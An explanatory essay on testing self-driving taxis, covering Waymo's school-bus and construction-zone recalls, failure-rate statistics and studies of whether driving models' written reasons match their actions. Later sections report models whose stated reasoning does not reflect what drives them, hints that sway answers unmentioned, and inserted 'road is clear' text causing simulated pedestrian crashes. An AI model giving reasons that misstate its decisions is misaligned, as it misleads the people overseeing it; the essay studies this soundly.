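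A software update can change behaviour that its engineers did not intend to change. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals. In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped for a school bus and then drove past it while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo explained why in its defect report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off to clear the way.

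The update changed how the car predicted what other road users would do, but the fault affected whether the car stayed still. An engineer who checked only the new predictions might have found them more accurate than the old ones and missed the fault.

Some systems also keep learning while in use. Suppose the taxi adjusted its braking according to passengers' ratings, and passengers preferred gentle stops. Its braking might change slightly each week, until its stopping distances no longer matched those the testers had measured. Engineers know when an update happens, so they can compare the taxi's behaviour before and after it. With continuous learning, no single change may be big enough to prompt a new test.

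### From the operating domain to a safe stop

The company begins by stating the operating domain. Draft rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles in 2025 would require a manufacturer to identify the domain in its application and certify that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. Limiting the domain gives engineers fewer situations to test, and they can narrow it further when they discover a problem they can't yet fix.

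In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. It was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report in May. Such restrictions depend on somebody knowing where the danger is. Waymo can close a road to its cars when heavy rain is forecast, but that wouldn't help if a burst water main flooded the road on a dry day.

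Within the domain, engineers test by scenario. A scenario is a repeatable situation with features they can vary, such as the pedestrian's speed, the light or the position of a parked van. Eight features with five possible values each give 5^8, or 390,625, versions of a single crossing. That is too many to stage on a track, so most have to run in simulation. Scenario tests show clearly whether one version of the software handles particular cases. NHTSA plans to build on this by defining "behavioral competencies" for driverless vehicles, with tests to measure them, as Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*.

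A simulation includes only what its makers put in. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of an existing robot arm for capturing space debris. To check the arm, the researchers drew up 20 requirements, covering tasks such as choosing a grasping point and avoiding collisions. Some requirements appeared to be met in simulation, but the physical arm then revealed limits that the simulation had not shown. Another team studied a robot that should hand a table leg to a human co-worker only when the person's gaze, hand position and grip are right. The team combined several methods, including formal proof and simulation, so that each could check the others.

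Some systems are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. Porter and colleagues suggest treating these like trainee doctors. A system's owners first allow it to do only the least risky task, under supervision, and record what it would have done with its riskier abilities. They let it do more as the records show that it is safe. For instance, a taxi could drive itself on city streets, while a human drives it on freeways and the software only logs the decisions it would have made. The log can't show how other drivers would have reacted to those decisions, since the taxi never carried them out.

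Most random scenarios are easy, so testers also search for failures deliberately. A search program runs a simulated crossing, measures the gap the taxi left, changes the conditions to make the gap smaller, and repeats. The program can find a combination of conditions within hours that the fleet might not meet for years. The results don't show how often the taxi will fail, because the program selects unusually hard cases.

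Testers who search for hard cases in simulation can estimate how much those cases add to the real failure rate if they know how common the cases are. Suppose a driverless taxi fails 50 of 1,000 simulated trials when low sun is directly behind a pedestrian. If those conditions occur at one real crossing in 10,000, they add 0.05 × 0.0001, or five failures per million crossings. A search that finds no failures doesn't rule out failures that another method or simulator might find.

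Engineers can prove some things about a system without running trials, using formal verification. They write a requirement in mathematical language and check it against every possible sequence of steps in a model of the software. For example, a taxi that has stopped for a school bus might be required to stay still until the bus's signals are off. If the taxi's decision-making consists of explicit rules, a model checker could find a sequence in which a rule about clearing the way overrides the rule about waiting. Farrell and colleagues describe a similar check on the decision-making of a domestic robot. They note that explicit rules are usually easier to verify than machine learning, but that machine learning usually works better on large problems.

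The proof applies to the model, so it is of little use if the model leaves something out. It also assumes the inputs are correct. An engineer might prove that the taxi never moves off while its software registers a school bus with flashing lights, but the taxi would still drive on if its cameras missed the lights.

Because perception makes mistakes, the software should estimate how wrong it could be. Suppose the taxi predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. Engineers take 999 recorded crossings that they did not use for training, measure the error in each prediction and rank the errors from smallest to largest. If the 990th is 1.4 metres, a margin of 1.4 metres around the next prediction will contain the pedestrian at least 99% of the time. Statisticians call this conformal prediction, and it works even for a black box. The guarantee holds only if the next pedestrian comes from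 the same mix as the recorded ones, and the 99% is an average over all pedestrians. If one pedestrian in 100 is a child, the margin could be too small for every child and still contain 99% of pedestrians.

The estimate is also useless unless it changes what the taxi does. The Waymo car at the flooded road detected a possible danger, but its software only slowed the car when it should have stopped it.

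A run-time monitor is a program that checks the system against a rule while it is working. Farrell and colleagues describe one that watches the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker in a simulated warehouse. Monitors on the debris-catching arm detected faults that the researchers had introduced on purpose. A monitor needs no forecast of every situation, since it only has to recognise when something breaks the rule, but it may recognise this too late. A taxi travelling at speed v, with a reaction delay t and braking at a rate a, needs this distance to stop:

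d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 29 metres per second (65 mph), with a half-second delay and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the taxi needs about 85 metres to stop. If the monitor first detects a line of cones 60 metres ahead, the taxi can't stop in time. At 15 metres per second, it needs about 26 metres. This is a good reason for a taxi to slow down when it might be approaching a construction zone, before this is confirmed.

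Finally, the system needs a safe fallback for when a monitor raises an alarm. Farrell and colleagues give the example of a drone that inspects mines, where GPS doesn't work. If it loses its signal, it has to retrace its path and land. A driverless taxi will usually try to stop somewhere out of the way. A fallback can limit the harm from failures that nobody predicted, but only if the system detects that something is wrong. If a taxi classifies a horse as a car with 98.7% confidence, nothing prompts it to stop. Stopping can also cause harm. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo taxis shut down during a power cut in San Francisco. A power cut can stop many taxis at once, and they might block a fire engine.

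### What testers can infer about a black box

These tests cover particular cases, and the company also wants to know about the cases in between. Testers choose a few conditions that should affect performance and infer from the results how the system will do across the whole range. Porter and colleagues argue that testers can't make this inference if the system is a black box. To choose the conditions well, testers have to know what the system's decisions depend on.

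A self-driving taxi that brakes correctly for pedestrians at noon and at midnight may still fail to do so at dusk. If its software relies on the contrast between a person and the background, dusk may be worse than either, because daylight is fading and the headlights add little. A tester who knows that the software relies on contrast will test at dusk, which they might not otherwise think to do.

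In their guide, Porter and colleagues recommend that testers obtain a model of what causes the system's decisions and check it before relying on it. Ideally, designers build the system so that this model is available from the start. Otherwise, testers have to work it out from early trials, perhaps with the help of explanation methods. The guide also recommends that the buyer acquire rights to the decision software, because commercial secrecy had already turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for their testers.

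A good reply to this argument is that testers can estimate the failure rate on real journeys from a random sample of them without knowing how the software works, just as pollsters don't need a theory of each voter's mind. However, the estimate holds only for the same software on the same mix of journeys. When the company enters a snowier city or installs an update, the testers must either sample again or have a reason to think the old results still apply, and that reason has to come from knowledge of how the system works.

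Access to the software is not enough to establish how a system will behave. Waymo's engineers could inspect their own system in full, but they still released an update that made cars drive past school buses. Their access did help them find the cause within weeks.

### How many miles are enough

If the company relies on sampling, it needs to know how large the sample must be. Suppose each of n independent trials has the same probability p of failing. The chance of no failures at all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is only 5%:

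(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A self-driving taxi that handles 300 test crossings perfectly could still fail at one crossing in 100. If its failure rate were higher than that, testers would have seen at least one failure in those 300 crossings more than 95% of the time.

Traffic deaths are so rare that it takes a great deal of driving to show that autonomous vehicles have a low death rate. A common benchmark is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its vehicles have a lower rate, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death. If someone does die, the company needs more miles.

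| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Even a very safe system could easily fail this test. Taxis twice as safe as the benchmark would still average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, and would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without any.

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. This does not mean the company has almost proved its cars less deadly than human drivers, even though the total is close to 275 million. The calculation behind that figure requires that nobody died, and its benchmark covers all American roads, including rural highways. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

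Waymo has much better evidence on injuries, which are far more common than deaths. Its own analysis of five metropolitan areas finds 82% fewer crashes with injuries than it would expect from human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports similar results from an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places and years. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, and its rate of crashes that people would normally report to the police was 68% lower. The second figure ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

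The researchers could make this comparison only because Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage. Other operators don't have to disclose theirs, so nobody outside those companies can work out their crash rates.

A software update weakens the evidence from past miles, because an earlier version of the system drove them. The faulty school-bus release was current for 11 weeks, from 20 August to 5 November 2025. At two million miles a week, a release would gather at most 22 million miles in that time. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be 3/22,000,000, or 13.6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 12 times the benchmark. Clubic reports that Waymo added 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, one release would have to stay unchanged for more than 16 months to reach 275 million miles.

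It would be too strict to throw away all the old miles, since most updates leave most of the software alone. One compromise is to give them partial credit:

effective miles = new miles + w × old miles

Here w is between 0 and 1. It might be close to 1 for an update that changes only the colour of the passenger's screen, but it should be much lower for one that changes how the software predicts other road users, as the school bus example showed. The value has to come from an engineering argument about what the update could affect, because that can't be learned from the old mileage.

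The trials are not independent either, because every taxi in the fleet runs similar software. If one misreads a particular set of cones, the next will probably misread them too. A million miles of driving past the same few hundred junctions is also weaker evidence than a million miles on varied roads. For rare situations, it makes more sense to count encounters than miles. To show that the taxi drives past fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses, the company would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure, so replaying one simulated encounter 3,000 times would not count.

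### What testing missed at Waymo

The first known school-bus event with the faulty release came on 22 September 2025, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. The company found it through its own monitoring. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the cause. They corrected the fault in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December the company decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo told NHTSA that the fault was linked to 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

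NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after a single reported incident. Because the fleet was driving two million miles a week, the agency judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. It based this forecast on mileage and one failure, without access to the software, and later reports supported it. Topka (2025) noted in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email sent to Waymo on 24 November, that the city's school district had documented 19 incidents. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when buses collect and drop off children, which would have narrowed the operating domain until the company could show that its fix worked.

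The incidents continued after the fix. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The board later began looking into another case, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

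The January incident looked like the earlier ones to people on the pavement, but its immediate cause was different. The software stopped the car correctly and asked for help, but the remote staff gave it the wrong answer. No test of the software alone would have found this problem. The company would have had to test the car together with its remote staff, using real video and realistic time pressure, and count how often the staff answered incorrectly.

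In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the reply doesn't include the number of stopped school buses the cars have met since then, and schools close for the summer.

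A similar sequence of failures occurred in construction zones on faster roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

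Waymo restricted freeway driving again and, in June, recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned zones in advance and to let remote staff do more if a car enters one. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 11 November, the California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo stressed that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, but suspended freeway rides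 in every city where it offered them.

Waymo's good record on injuries could not have ruled out these failures. Clubic notes that the company's comparison with human drivers covers only city streets, and the failures happened on freeways. Even on city streets, an average over millions of ordinary miles is little evidence of how a car will behave in the few moments when it meets a stopped school bus.

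The earlier incidents were also a small sample for judging the fix. The recall report lists 13 entries into construction zones, on three days. If the new software had handled replays of all 13 correctly, and each had been independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in similar zones would still have been about 21%. Five of the entries came on one day and seven on another, so the true uncertainty was greater. To learn more, engineers would need to test the software on many zones that were not used to design the fix, with different cones, signs, lighting and road layouts. Waymo has continued freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can take over if a car heads for the cones.

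## Producing explanations and testing whether they are true

The tests a company runs before launch show when its driverless taxi brakes, but often not why. If the taxi brakes hard for a shadow, an engineer has to find out what the software responded to before she can fix the problem. Some methods record the reasons while the software is deciding, and others reconstruct them afterwards. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) calls the recorded explanations intrinsic and the reconstructed ones post hoc.

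An explanation can convince people without being faithful to what produced the behaviour. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) credits this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued in 2020 that testing faithfulness requires an intervention. A tester has to change something and see whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies.

According to Beyer and colleagues, explainable AI dates to 1994, when a program in a flight simulation explained its own actions, and the term appeared in 2004. From 2017 to 2021, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, ran a programme called Explainable AI. It sought models that people could understand without much loss of performance, both for analysing data and for controlling autonomous systems. DARPA's measures of success included whether users could predict what a system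 would do. Beyer and colleagues reviewed 105 studies of systems that explain themselves and found no standard way to evaluate the explanations. Most of the proposals had not got beyond the concept stage.

### Reasons recorded during the decision

If explicit rules or goals control the taxi's main decisions, the software can log its reasons directly. For each decision, it records the time, what it has detected, the actions it considered, the rule that excluded each rejected action, and the action it chose. At the crossing, the entry might contain a person at the kerb 14 metres ahead, the rule about giving way, "continue" as a rejected action and "brake" as the chosen one. A second program can turn this into "Stopping for a person at the crossing" for the passenger, while the engineer reads the whole entry.

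A log of this kind would help explain a fault like the one that sent Waymo's cars past school buses, because the entry would show which rule overrode the decision to wait. But the log is faithful only if the code that makes the choice also writes the entry. If a separate program infers the reason from the taxi's movements, it may record a pedestrian as the reason when the taxi slowed for a pothole. Engineers can check the entry by replaying the decision without the pedestrian. If the taxi still slows, the pedestrian was not the only reason and may not have been a reason at all.

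Another option is to make the decision with a model simple enough to read. Suppose the taxi gives a person two points for standing within a metre of the kerb, one for facing the road and two for moving towards it, and brakes at three points or more. It would brake for somebody standing at the kerb facing the road, who scores three, but not for somebody standing there facing away, who scores two. An engineer can see without any trials that the taxi wouldn't brake for a child who is facing away but about to step back into the road. Rudin argues for using readable models wherever they perform well enough.

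Both methods need inputs that people understand, such as "person" or "facing the road". In a driverless taxi, a neural network usually produces those inputs from camera images, and neither method explains how the network does so.

### Dividing a decision among its inputs

Attribution methods score each input by how much it contributed to a decision. To explain why a driverless taxi braked, an engineer can cover one small patch of the image at a time and measure how much the probability of braking falls. The results form a heat map, with the brightest colours on the patches that mattered most. Covering one patch at a time can mislead when two cues support the same decision, because the taxi may still brake when either one is covered.

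Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for sharing a payout among players, deal with this by considering every combination of cues. Suppose the taxi's software responds to two cues, a pedestrian and a braking car ahead.

| Cues present | Probability of braking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Pedestrian only | 0.6 |
| Braking car only | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.7 |

Together, the cues raise the probability by 0.6, from 0.1 to 0.7. To divide that increase, the method adds the cues one at a time in each possible order. If the pedestrian comes first, the pedestrian adds 0.5 and the car then adds 0.1. If the car comes first, it adds 0.3 and the pedestrian then adds another 0.3. Each cue's share is its average over the two orders:

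Pedestrian: (0.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.4

Braking car: (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2

For n cues, the share of cue i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S runs over every set of cues that leaves out i, |S| is the number of cues in the set, and v(S) is the probability of braking when only those cues are present. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the cues in S come before i.

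The shares always add up to the total increase, but they don't predict what happens when a cue changes. The braking car has a share of 0.2, yet it adds 0.3 on its own and only 0.1 beside the pedestrian. If the braking car drives off while the pedestrian stays, the probability falls from 0.7 to 0.6, not to the 0.5 that subtracting the car's share would give.

A second taxi could have the same shares and behave differently. Suppose its probabilities are 0.1 with neither cue, 0.5 with the pedestrian, 0.3 with the car and 0.7 with both. The shares are again 0.4 and 0.2, but this time the probability falls to 0.5 when the car drives off. An engineer who had only the shares couldn't tell the two taxis apart. She would need the full table of probabilities, which is easy to provide for two cues but not for 20, which have more than a million combinations. Software therefore usually estimates Shapley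 values from a sample of those combinations.

The engineer must also decide how to represent a missing cue. She could replace the pedestrian with a grey rectangle or with a realistic picture of the empty pavement. The network's training images may not have included grey rectangles on streets, so it may respond to the rectangle itself. The two choices can therefore give different shares for the same stop.

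### Asking what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. To find one, a program searches for the smallest change to the input x that alters the system's choice:

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

Suppose the first taxi brakes whenever the probability is above 0.5. The probability is 0.6 without the car ahead, so the taxi still brakes, but 0.4 without the pedestrian, so it continues. The engineer can therefore say that the taxi would not have braked without the pedestrian, which the Shapley shares alone don't establish. Crash investigators similarly ask what would have happened if one factor had been different.

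People also seem to find this form of explanation helpful. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024), in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, describe research that compared several types of explanation for a car's behaviour. "Why not" explanations, which cover why the car did one thing instead of another, improved people's understanding most.

The smallest change that reverses a decision may be a faint pattern of pixels that no camera would record, so the search has to be limited to realistic changes. Several realistic changes may also reverse the same decision. The taxi might have continued if the pedestrian had been absent, had stood two metres further back, or had faced the other way, and someone has to choose which of these to report.

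*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) defines more precisely what should count as a reason. An object is active if removing it for the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. A dormant object makes no difference now but could become active within half a second through one physically possible change. Every other visible object is a distractor. If a car crosses a junction on a green light, the light is active, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant, and a van parked on the shoulder is a distractor. The statement "I continued past the parked van" would be true, but it would not explain the car's behaviour because the van did not affect it.

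### Looking inside the network

Engineers can also record the network's internal activity for thousands of images, then train a small classifier to tell from that activity alone whether a pedestrian was present. If the classifier succeeds on new images, the activity contains information about pedestrians, but this doesn't show that the taxi uses the information when it brakes. To find out, engineers have to switch off the relevant activity and see whether the braking changes.

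*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) applies this test to chain-of-thought, the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. The experiment compared the internal features active when the model answered directly with those active when it wrote out its reasoning first. Switching off the features common to both had a similarly large effect whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning, and switching off those active only during written reasoning had no further effect. The written reasoning therefore seems to have relied on much the same internal process as a direct answer. The experiment doesn't settle whether the written reasoning described that process accurately.

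A less demanding method is to measure attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it produces its output. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, did this with a driving model that writes out its reasoning before planning a path. While it planned, its final layer gave 27% of its attention to text about the car's speed, past movement and route, 19% to its own reasoning and less than 2% to the camera images. They conclude that the reasoning and the plan are almost entirely disconnected. The attention figures alone can't support that conclusion, because 19% is a substantial share and attention doesn't measure influence. The paper's experiments with altered inputs are better evidence.

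### Reasons in words

Several recent driving systems are vision-language-action models. Such a model takes in camera images and information about the car's recent movement, generates one or more sentences of reasoning, and then generates a trajectory, which is a list of the car's positions over the next few seconds. For example, Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 might generate "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red", followed by a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds. Written reasoning is the easiest kind of explanation to read, and these models produce it without a separate program.

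The trajectory doesn't have to depend on the text. If x is the model's input, c the text and a the trajectory, the model first draws c from p(c | x) and then draws a from p(a | c, x). Because the second step also uses x, the model can plan directly from the input images and speed, with little use of the text.

Training can encourage explanations that may not reflect how a system made its decision. Song and colleagues created about 50,000 training examples from recordings of human drivers. They gave the language model GPT-4.1 a description of each scene and the path the driver then took, and had it explain the path. A model trained on such examples learns to write text that would justify a good path, but the examples don't require it to use that text when choosing its own path.

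### Four ways to test an explanation

One way to test an explanation is to remove the inputs it marks as important. If a heat map highlights the pedestrian's legs, the tester covers them, then covers other patches of the same size for comparison. If covering the legs lowers the probability of braking much more than covering the other patches does, that is some evidence for the map. The test can miss a cue when another cue can make up for its removal. In the Shapley example, the braking car adds 0.3 to the probability on its own, but removing it while the pedestrian is there lowers the probability by only 0.1. Testers should therefore remove cues together as well as one at a time.

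Another test is to replace the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones. The network then no longer recognises anything, so an explanation of what it learned ought to change completely. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) applied this test to popular heat-map methods. Some maps changed as they should, but others, including those from a method called guided backpropagation, still clearly outlined the object after the network's upper layers were randomised. These maps had looked convincing because they traced the edges in the photograph, which are there whatever the network has learned. A method that fails this test is useless for finding faults in the network, and passing it does not rule out other errors.

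Testers can also check whether explanations help people predict the system. They show one group some of the taxi's decisions with explanations and another group the same decisions without them. Both groups then predict what the taxi will do in new scenes. The scenes have to be new because an explanation such as "stopping for the pedestrian" gives away the answer for the scene it describes.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports experiments in which about 3,800 people worked with models that estimated apartment prices. The models used either two features or eight, and only some participants could see how they worked. People who could see the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its estimates. But people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing when it made a serious mistake, apparently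 because they had too much information to take in. An explanation can also help people predict what a system will do without accurately describing how the system works. For example, a passenger who hears that a taxi "always rests at this corner at sunset" will predict the stop correctly, even though the explanation is false.

When a system gives its reasons in words, testers can alter them and see whether the action changes. Nguyen and colleagues describe two earlier studies of language models. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. Turpin and colleagues put biasing hints in the question, which shifted a model's answers by up to 36% although its reasoning didn't mention the hints.

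### Whether driving models act on their stated reasons

Song and colleagues trained several versions of a driving model and compared their simulation scores for plans covering three seconds. Higher scores are better. The other vehicles in the simulation followed recorded paths and didn't react to the car.

| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, then a trajectory | 92.38 |
| Trajectory only | 92.60 |
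| Trajectory only, with no camera images | 92.54 |
| Reasoning, with a contradictory decision swapped in | 92.17 |
| Reasoning, without text about speed, past movement or route | 79.19 |

The reasoning and the images each made almost no difference. The model could apparently do well by continuing whatever the car was already doing. The researchers then mirrored the car's past sideways movement, so a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned path switched sides too, but the text still gave correct reasons for the original direction. They found this contradiction in every sample they inspected.

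This is strong evidence about what these models had learned, but the scores are a limited test of faithfulness. They measure the quality of the trajectory, so a contradictory decision could have changed the path without worsening its score. The car's current speed also largely determines where it will be after three seconds. A model that rarely relies on its reasoning on ordinary roads might still rely on it when a tree blocks the lane.

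Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measured how far the path itself moved. They tested four existing models by editing the text that each one had generated, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" or by swapping in a decision from another scene. A model might also react to new wording that means the same thing, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

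effect of meaning = movement after the edit − movement after a paraphrase

They then compared this with how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. For Alpamayo 1.5, the most effective change of meaning moved the path an average of 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did. Blanking out the cameras moved it 3.28 metres, about five times as far, so the text mattered, but much less than the images. They also checked whether each model's unedited path ended on the side its own text had named.

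| Model | Effect of changing the text's meaning | Paths that ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Small; deleting the text had a larger effect | 187 of 202 on one dataset, 66 of 74 on another |
| ORION | Very small; deleting the text had a larger effect | Too few cases to judge |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Clear for one of three kinds of edit | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Clear for all three kinds | 71 of 155 |

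AutoVLA's path nearly always matched its text, yet changing the meaning of the text had little effect on the path, probably because both respond to the same scene. A passenger could use the text to predict the car's next move, but an engineer could not rely on it to find out what caused the move.

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber found the same pattern in ORION. Its text and actions usually agreed in simulation, but the text affected its actions regardless of what the words meant. The researchers took one piece of text that had accompanied braking and inserted it throughout a drive along an empty road. This shortened the distance ORION planned to travel over three seconds by an average of 0.437 metres. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect, at 0.429 metres. Replacing all the text with the word "depicts", repeated, nearly doubled the reduction to 0.846 metres.

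Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the inserted text. When the team inserted text about a car ahead on the same empty road, the simulated vehicle braked, and after 5.9 seconds it was 20.1 metres behind where it would have been without the text. They then put obstacles in the simulation, and the vehicle stopped for them every time. When they added text saying that the road was clear, the vehicle hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it always stopped for a car blocking the lane.

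These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads, because Alpamayo learned from real footage and its vision may work less well in an unfamiliar simulator, which would give the text more influence. The trials still show a tradeoff for designers. If the text affects the driving, a false statement in it can cause a crash. Removing that influence would protect the car from such mistakes, but the text could then no longer explain what the car does.

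A weak response to altered text is also hard to interpret. A model might normally use its reasoning but ignore a false statement that the cameras plainly contradict, as a passenger would want. Nguyen and colleagues accept that strong visual evidence can hide a real contribution from the text. Nonsense text is a better test, because a model that used the meaning should respond differently to shuffled words than to the original sentence.

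Alpamayo 1.5's path matched its stated direction in only 71 of 155 cases, which is surprising for a model that responds to meaning. The way Manalu and colleagues measured direction may partly explain this. They looked at which side the path ended on, so a car that nudges left within its lane on a road that bends right could count as a contradiction. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) warn in *Drive the Thoughts* that a curve can look like a lane change if the analysis ignores the shape of the road.

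Yu and colleagues labelled 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's outputs by hand. They counted a stated reason as reliable if it fitted the scene, proposed something safe and made sense. Fifty of the reasons failed, and 43 of those included a claim that the images didn't support, such as describing a vehicle in the next lane as "directly ahead". Reasons for staying in lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but reasons for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. The trajectory didn't match the reason in 26 of the 100 reliable cases, which left only 74 of the 150 outputs with both a reliable reason and a trajectory that matched it.

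The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so these figures don't estimate how often the model goes wrong in ordinary traffic. One person labelled most of the cases. A second person independently checked ten and agreed on nine.

Tests that edit the images give a more favourable result on whether the text responds to the scene. Manalu and colleagues had each of three models name the object that mattered, erased it from the images along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. In the new text, the models never treated the missing object as still present. However, the new path didn't always match the manoeuvre that the new text described, so text that updates correctly when the scene changes can still be a poor guide to what the car does.

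Models also often fail to identify what matters in a scene. Chembu and colleagues tested 13 models on questions about active, dormant and distractor objects. Most questions had only two possible answers, yet the best model answered just 70.6% correctly and four did worse than chance. Models that answered more questions correctly were no better at adjusting their trajectories when the researchers described a change to the scene. An AI model drafted the causal diagrams behind the answer key, and human reviewers had to correct 46% of them.

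### Making the reasons and actions agree

Developers can train a model to keep its words and actions consistent. Text affected Alpamayo 1.5 three to five times as much as it affected the earlier Alpamayo-R1, and Nguyen and colleagues credit this kind of training for the difference. Manalu and colleagues also tested R1, and both groups say the model they tested had not been trained this way. Yu and colleagues describe such training as part of R1's design, so the accounts may refer to different versions.

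A model can get better at driving without giving better reasons for what it does. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model decides. They compared Alpamayo models on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The trajectories often improved even when a human reviewer judged the reasoning to be no better, or worse.

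The researchers then trained a separate model, called Pinocchio, to look for inconsistencies between the scene, each step of the reasoning and the final path, and rewarded the driving model for avoiding them. By their measure, faithfulness was 4% higher than with an existing method that rewards agreement between words and actions, and 18% higher than with training on trajectory errors alone. On artificial images of rare situations, the model responded to changes in the scene 1.6 times as much as a leading model.

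Consistency is necessary for this kind of faithfulness but doesn't prove it, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. A model could calculate its path directly from the images and then produce text that fits both. To rule this out, testers have to change a step in the reasoning and check that the path changes to match. If they overwrite "keep lane" with "turn right", the path should turn right, even though the images favoured staying in lane. A car that passed this test every time would also follow every dangerous mistake in its text, so a company may not want a perfect score.

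A company can instead check for mismatches while the car is driving. Yu and colleagues built a monitor that uses a language model to check whether the stated reason agrees with the planned path, given the path's position relative to the lanes. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of mismatches detected with the share of alarms that are correct. Adding the lane information raised the scores from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, depending on the language model. Mismatches are worth detecting because 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. But false alarms were common, and a taxi that stopped for every alarm would create new hazards.

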